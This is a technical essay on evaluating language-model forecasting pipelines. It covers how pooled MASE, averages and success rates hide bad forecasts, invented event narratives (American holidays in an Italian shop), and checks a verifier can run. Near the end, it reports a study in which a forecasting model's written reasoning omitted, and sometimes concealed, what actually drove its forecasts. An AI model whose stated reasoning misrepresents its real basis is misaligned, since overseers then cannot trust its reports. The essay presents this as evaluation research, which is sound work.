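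Faulty output may also explain the largest relative increase in error, which occurred on transformer temperatures measured every 15 minutes. The squared error rose almost ninefold, from 2.36 to 20.51. In a separate speed test, four forecasts for this dataset failed the format check, but this is only weak evidence because that test used differently trained versions of Qwen3-4B.

To measure the value of the criticism, Pan and colleagues would have to remove only Grok 4's judgement and keep the format check and the fallback to the average. A program can check the format with almost no computation, so the grid operator should include this check whether or not a critic proves useful.

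## How a good average error can hide a nonsensical forecast

A format check catches missing values, but a complete forecast with a good score can still make no sense. The verifier rejected one of the pasta forecasts that Ahamed and colleagues published, which contains negative sales even though its MASE of 0.884 is low enough to count as a success. It also rejected an electricity forecast with a MASE of 0.809 that departs from the stable trend in its plan, breaks the weekly pattern and, according to the verifier, "becomes nonsensical towards the end of the horizon".

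Both forecasts passed on MASE because it is an average, so a large error in one channel, one series or a few days can have little effect on it. The explanation doesn't affect the score at all.

### One channel hidden by another

For example, a share forecast might have two channels, price and trading volume. The price forecast could be much less accurate than the seasonal naive method was on past data, while the volume forecast is much more accurate.

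| Channel | Forecast's error | Naive error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (dollars) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Volume (shares) | 20,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 0.4 |
| Both pooled | 20,000,000.05 | 50,000,000.01 | 0.4 |

Pooling means adding up the errors of all channels before dividing. The price errors are so small in absolute terms that they don't visibly affect the result. Calculating a MASE for each channel and averaging the two gives 2.7, which reveals the problem. With more channels, even this average may hide a bad forecast. If one channel has a MASE of 3 and four others have 0.4, the average is 0.92, which still counts as a success.

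Ahamed and colleagues do not specify which method they use. Their formula for the MASE has no symbol for the channel, although their stock tasks have five channels: the opening, high, low and closing prices and the volume. Their MAE clearly mixes dollars with shares, because the direct forecasts of Gemini 3 Pro for Amazon have an MAE of 6.36 million, and only the volume can produce an error that large. In the task from March 1998, Amazon's share price was about $0.33, adjusted for later splits. Forecasting zero for all four prices would have added only about 0.3 to an average in the millions.

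The MASE seems to have the same problem. Since the MAE for shares is almost entirely volume error, one can compare how the two scores change when a model explains its forecast first:

| Model and shares | MAE, direct | MAE, with explanation | MASE, direct | MASE, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Amazon | 6.36 million | 10.5 million (+65%) | 0.715 | 1.114 (+56%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Apple | 17.9 million | 25.9 million (+45%) | 0.838 | 1.178 (+41%) |
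| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Apple | 19.7 million | 35.7 million (+81%) | 0.939 | 1.589 (+69%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Apple | 19.0 million | 35.4 million (+86%) | 0.930 | 1.651 (+78%) |

The MASE rises almost in step with the volume error. If it averaged five channel scores, volume would count for only one fifth, and the two could move together this closely only if the price forecasts had worsened at nearly the same rate. The simpler explanation is that the MASE pools all five channels into one calculation. Pooling would also help explain the MASE of 0.106 in the Apple example, where a huge spike in past volume would have made the denominator very large. If the channels were pooled, the loop chose its explanations of share prices mainly by how well they forecast trading volume.

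### Values that cannot occur

An average error also ignores how the channels relate to each other. *Forecasting open-high-low-close data contained in candlestick chart* (2021) gives three rules for a share's daily opening, high, low and closing prices: all four must be positive, the high must exceed the low, and the opening and closing prices must lie between them. Suppose a share reaches a high of 101 dollars and closes at 100. A forecast with a high of 99.5 and a close of 100.5 is off by 1.5 and 0.5 dollars, or 1 dollar on average. If the naive method typically missed by 4 dollars, the MASE is 0.25. Yet the forecast is impossible, because it has the share closing above its highest price of the day.

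A program can enforce such rules. Replacing negative sales with zero never increases the error, because true sales are never below zero. But it can hide a deeper fault. In the pasta example, the plan was for a gentle upward trend, but the forecast fell below zero. Replacing the negative values would make the forecast possible and lower its MASE slightly, but its trend would still be the opposite of the plan's. A verifier should therefore record the violation before it corrects the values.

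### One disastrous series among many

The choice of average matters when a benchmark combines many series. Imagine that the grid operator forecasts demand in ten districts, with a MASE of 0.5 in nine of them and 50 in the tenth:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 |
| Success rate | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.45 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten values. By this measure, the forecasts look clearly better than the naive method, even though the errors in one district are fifty times as large as the naive method's usual errors.

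*fev-bench* (2025), which covers many forecasting tasks, averages relative errors with a geometric mean because a model with half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another should score the same as the baseline. The choice of baseline also doesn't affect the ranking of the models, and a single unusual series can't determine that ranking. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* also uses a geometric mean, even though it found that edited forecasts produced more extreme outliers. This is sensible for ranking models, but the operator still needs a usable forecast for the tenth district.

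Two further rules in *fev-bench* reduce the effect of failures on a model's score. The benchmark limits every relative error to the range from 0.01 to 100. If the tenth district's relative error were 5,000, the geometric mean would be 1.26 without the limit and 0.85 with it. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark uses the seasonal naive method's error instead. This keeps the comparison complete but makes a crash look like a mediocre forecast.

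A very good result can also distort the geometric mean. *This Time is Different* (2025) tests forecasts of computer-monitoring data, in which some series contain constant stretches that a model can forecast with no error. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however bad the other forecasts are. The paper therefore uses a shifted version, which adds a constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. It also reports separately on series where the seasonal naive error is zero, since dividing by it would be meaningless.

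A disastrous forecast raises the arithmetic mean of the errors, but so do many poor ones, and the mean alone can't show which occurred. Ahamed and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, on car parts. Its average MASE was 0.441 when it forecast directly and 13.0 when it explained its forecast first. An average of 13.0 could come from terrible forecasts in most cases or enormous errors in a few. The standard deviation of 3.2 between runs makes a few extreme errors more likely, but confirming this would require the distribution of errors.

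### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate counts MASEs of 0.05 and 0.99 equally as successes, and MASEs of 1.01 and 50 equally as failures. Datasets with similar success rates can therefore carry very different risks. The table shows the best candidate's MASE for each task, based on figures from Ahamed and colleagues.

| Dataset | Tasks with a reference | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
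| Solar power | 70% | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Car parts | 67% | 0.48 | 3.26 |
| Wikipedia visits | 58% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| Cloud storage | 59% | 0.93 | 2.58 |

Car parts look easier to forecast than solar power by the median and slightly harder by the share of tasks with a reference. But for one in ten car-parts tasks, even the best candidate had a MASE of 3.26 or more. The loop picked these candidates using the actual outcomes, so someone who had to choose in advance would probably see even larger errors on the worst tasks.

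A useless forecast can also succeed on car parts, which sell only occasionally. Suppose a part sells one unit in each of five months, scattered at random over 25 months. A forecast of zero for every month is wrong five times, so its MAE is 0.2. The seasonal naive forecast is wrong whenever exactly one of the two months it compares has a sale, which happens 32 per cent of the time. The zero forecast therefore has a MASE of about 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.63 and counts as a success, although a garage that relied on it would never stock the part. A forecast of the true average, 0.2 units a month, has an MAE of 0.32 and a MASE of about 1.0, so it fails. Some of the low scores on this dataset may come from forecasts close to zero.

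### The right event on the wrong day

Average error also favors forecasts without events when the timing of an event is uncertain. Suppose demand will be 60 megawatts above normal on Tuesday and normal on all other days. A forecaster who expects the spike on Wednesday is off by 60 megawatts on both days, for a total error of 120. A forecaster who expects no spike is off only on Tuesday, for a total of 60. The second forecast has half the error, but only the first would have warned the operator of a spike.

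With absolute errors, forecasting the spike on a particular day lowers the expected error only if the spike has a more than 50 per cent chance of falling on that day. Suppose the spike is certain to come, with a 30 per cent chance of Monday, 40 per cent of Tuesday and 30 per cent of Wednesday. Choosing Tuesday gives an expected error of 0.6 × 120 = 72, which is worse than the flat forecast's 60.

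Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes how it leads models trained on squared error to produce weather maps that are too smooth. In a simplified version, both the outcome $Y$ and the forecast $X$ vary around zero. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The expected squared error is then

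$$E\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = 1 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma$$

which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an expected error of 1.0, the same as a flat line. A forecast with half the real variation has 0.75. The lowest error therefore goes to a forecast whose storms are only half as strong as real ones.

In a feedback loop, this can remove a true event from the plan. If the first plan puts a heatwave a day late, the high MASE doesn't reveal the reason, and the diagnostic model may recommend a smaller adjustment. The next forecast will have a lower error, which seems to confirm the advice, even though moving the heatwave one day earlier would have removed the error altogether.

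A model's error can fall even when it is no longer shown the pattern it is supposed to continue. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026) tested models on histories with all variation removed, and nearly all the forecasts moved closer to the average of the original history. With this shift, error fell more often than it rose for TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA, while the opposite was true of TimeOmni-VL.

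One remedy is a score that tolerates small errors in timing. In the example with Tuesday's spike, the verifier could compare total demand over every run of three consecutive days. Three of these runs include Tuesday, and the flat forecast is wrong by 60 in each, for a total error of 180. The forecast with the late spike is wrong by 60 in only two runs, the one that ends on Tuesday and the one that starts on Wednesday, so its total error is 120 and it now scores better than the flat forecast.

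Weather services use similar neighbourhood scores for maps, but these only reduce the problem. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) found that both scores still favour overly uniform forecasts to some extent. Tolerating timing errors also has a drawback, since a power station that starts on Wednesday can't supply electricity on Tuesday. The operator therefore needs the daily error as well.

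### American holidays in an Italian shop

Even a forecast with small errors everywhere can come with a false explanation. Ahamed and colleagues describe their pasta data as sales from a grocery store in Italy. Yet the plan they publish as a sample from this dataset, for spring and summer 2015, uses events in the United States:

- **Tornado outbreak, 5–10 May:** panic buying adds 3 to 5 units on the two days before, then sales drop to near zero.
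- **Memorial Day, 25 May:** shopping for pasta salad adds 1 to 3 units on the days before the holiday weekend.
- **Independence Day, 4 July:** shopping for cookouts adds 1 to 3 units on 1 and 2 July.

The plan also includes the American basketball finals and correctly assigns them no effect. It omits Italy's Republic Day on 2 June, when an Italian shop might really have closed.

To enter the benchmark, this plan should have passed the tests on both MASE and score. A rough calculation shows how it could pass the first. Suppose the shop normally sells five units a day and the naive error is three units, about the average implied by the published pasta scores. The tornado wrongly removes up to 30 units over six days. With mid-range values, the panic buying adds 8 units and the two holidays add 10. Spread over 96 days, these mistakes raise the average error by at most 0.5 units a day, or 0.17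 on the MASE. A forecast that would have scored 0.80 without them would still pass.

The verifier could have caught the wrong country, but its comments on other plans suggest that it doesn't check for this. The plan behind the forecast of negative pasta sales adjusts for the Super Bowl and a college basketball tournament, on the grounds that American fans prefer pizza and wings. It also changes the forecast because of the Super Bowl on 4 February, although it describes February as part of the history. The verifier's published comment mentions none of this.

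The verifier's feedback on the rejected electricity forecast listed a missing adjustment for Thanksgiving as a flaw. The series is called MT_012, a label from a widely used dataset of electricity customers in Portugal, where Thanksgiving is not a holiday. If the series comes from that dataset, the forecast was correct to leave out the adjustment.

These mistakes probably come from the search at the start of the loop, since a missing or wrong location hint would explain the American events. The later fact check might not catch them, because Memorial Day is real and Americans may well buy more pasta before it. The verifier rejected planted context from another domain in the test by Ahamed and colleagues, but here only the country is wrong.

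### Narrative bias

The false story in the pasta plan didn't worsen the forecast enough to make it fail. Ahamed and colleagues are also concerned with more harmful stories, and they use "narrative bias" for invented causal accounts that make a forecast worse. Their main evidence is that Gemini 3 Pro's MASE on Amazon shares rose from 0.715 to 1.114 when the model had to explain its forecast first. They also tested a third setting, in which the model searches for events from the period the history covers, predicts what events may follow and then forecasts.

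| Dataset | Direct forecast | With explanation | With predicted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.037 | 0.834 | 1.038 |
| Car parts | 0.821 | 0.672 | 0.646 |
| Road traffic | 0.831 | 1.077 | 1.431 |
| New York taxis | 0.677 | 1.147 | 1.010 |
| Amazon shares | 0.715 | 1.114 | 0.701 |
| Apple shares | 0.838 | 1.178 | 0.750 |

Forecasts were clearly worse on four of these datasets when the model explained them, but invented causes may not be the reason. The largest relative increase in error, 69 per cent, was for taxis, where demand follows a regular daily rhythm and can be forecast without a story about causes. On Amazon shares, the error fell back to 0.701 when the model wrote about past and future events, although this should have given it more opportunity to invent causes. If the MASE for shares mostly measures volume, the increase there may have little to do with what the model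 wrote about prices.

In the published example of narrative bias, Gemini 3 Pro explains its forecast for Amazon shares in July 2010 in technical terms, by trend and seasonality, and doesn't invent a cause either. Ahamed and colleagues call the explanation a hallucination, partly because the model treats the zero trend of the last three days as an artefact. But a seven-day moving average centred on each day has no value for the last three days, so the zeros could easily be an artefact. Their own plan for road traffic includes the same explanation for a trend that falls to zero.

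Gemini 3 Pro also relied on a seven-step cycle, a weak basis for a forecast because shares trade five days a week. The reference plan for the same task has a similar weakness, since it continues an "established weekly seasonality" from only 14 trading days.

The cloud storage results seem to be stronger evidence. When the models searched for events and predicted new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's MASE rose from 0.94 to 5.47 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.20 to 6.46. The judge's score for consistency between Gemini 2.5 Pro's text and numbers also fell from 3.85 to 1.32, where 1 means they are opposites. Ahamed and colleagues attribute the higher errors to narrative bias, since news has little influence on how much data a company's machines read and write. But if the models had followed bad stories, their numbers should still have matched their text.

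Another possible explanation is that some of the forecasts were simply on the wrong scale. The prompt for ordinary explanations includes an instruction to check that the forecast has the right order of magnitude, but the prompt for predicted events does not.

In their slides, Ahamed and colleagues treat a consistent explanation paired with a poor forecast as a sign of narrative bias, but this combination also fits an honest explanation of a bad guess. Telling the two apart would require removing the invented cause and checking whether the forecast improves.

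### When the words and the numbers agree

A model's numbers can closely follow its explanation even when both are wrong. On New York taxis, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.36 out of 5 for consistency but only 1.92 for its account of trend and seasonality, and its forecast had a MASE of 2.82. On Amazon shares, Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.98 for consistency and 1.83 for trend and seasonality.

Conversely, a model can explain correctly how a text should affect a forecast but not produce a better forecast. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) found many such cases in *Beyond Naïve Prompting* and call this the "Execution Gap". They wrote down the text's correct effect on the forecast for each of the 71 tasks in Context-is-Key. In one task, the history contains zeros from maintenance periods, and the forecast should ignore them. Five people checked each description, and three language models then judged whether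 a forecaster's explanation contained the description's key points.

To test whether the forecaster also used its explanation, the team compared its forecast with one it made without the text. They counted the forecast as improved if the CRPS, an error score for probability forecasts, fell by at least half in the period the text was about. Models with 14 billion parameters or more consistently explained the effect correctly, while those with about 3 billion failed on most tasks. Smaller models often explained the effect correctly without improving the forecast, and even the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.2, sometimes did the same. Some of these failures may be due to the strict threshold, because a model that used the text correctly but reduced its error by 40 per cent would count as failing. Ashok and colleagues therefore also report results for thresholds from 30 to 80 per cent.

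A consistency score would detect the Execution Gap if the numbers visibly contradict the text, but it can't detect the mistake in the taxi forecasts because that mistake is in the explanation itself.

### Checks for the verifier

Several quick checks together catch most of these failures, though no single one catches them all. The grid operator can run some of them on Sunday evening, before knowing the outcome. Others need true values, so the operator would have to run them on forecasts for past weeks.

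| Check | Needs true values | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values and their order | No | Negative sales, a close above the day's high | A flat or simply wrong forecast within the limits |
| Error for each channel | Yes | A bad price forecast hidden by volume | A few bad days within a channel |
| Worst series and 90th percentile | Yes | The tenth district | Failures of a kind that past data don't contain |
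| Place and date of each event | No | Memorial Day in Italy | A real local event with no effect |
| Event's position in the forecast | No | A planned spike that is missing or on another day | A wrong date in the plan |
| Direction and size of changes | No | A rising trend in the plan and a falling forecast | A plan and forecast that are wrong together |
| Forecast without the event | No | An event that has no influence on the numbers | A false event that does change them |

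An ordinary program can check the limits and calculate the errors. Estimating the tail of the errors takes many past forecasts, because with only 20, the 90th percentile depends on the two or three worst. The operator should also look at the worst forecasts individually, since a percentile doesn't show what went wrong.

Checking the timing of an event requires the daily values. The Judge of Nguyen and colleagues is supposed to check timing, but its prompt summarises long stretches of a forecast by their end points, range and mean. Such a summary shows how high a peak is but not on which day it falls. A program could instead use the daily values to find the largest departure from the normal pattern and compare its date with the plan's.

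Checking direction and size is easiest when the plan is specific. A program can test whether solar output on 7 April is between 10 and 30 per cent of normal, provided the plan defines normal, but it can't test whether a reduction is "moderate". When the plan is vague, a language model can at least check the direction, preferably without being shown the MASE, which might influence its answer.

The last check in the table is an experiment on the forecast itself:

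1. Remove every mention of one event from the plan and leave the rest unchanged.
2. Have the forecasting agent produce a new forecast from the shortened plan.
3. Compare the two forecasts on the days the event should affect, and on all other days.

Removing the tornado from the pasta plan should return forecast sales to normal for 5 to 10 May and leave July unchanged. If nothing changes in May, the forecast didn't depend on the tornado. If the whole forecast changes, the numbers depend on the plan in a way that its text doesn't explain. The agent should run at temperature 0, or several times, so that random variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the removal.

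A model may have accounted for an event even if removing the event leaves the forecast unchanged. The forecasting agent of Ahamed and colleagues also receives a description of the dataset, and a model that has the dates can lower its demand forecast for Christmas without being told to. A changed forecast shows only that the event affected the model's output. The forecast for the Italian shop would pass this check if removing the tornado raised the figure for May.

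The explanation can also be an unreliable record of what influenced the numbers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of a model that forecasts world events. In 23 per cent of the removals that had a large effect on the forecast, the model's written reasoning did not change. When they inserted misleading articles instead, the model concealed the articles' influence in only 2.9 per cent of cases. The questions were about single events, not time series, but the findings suggest that a verifier should remove evidence from the search results as well as from the plan.

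On past data, the verifier can also compare the errors with and without the event. If removing the event lowers the error, the event may have had no real effect, or the plan may have put it on the wrong day. The verifier should therefore try moving the event by a day in each direction before deleting it permanently.
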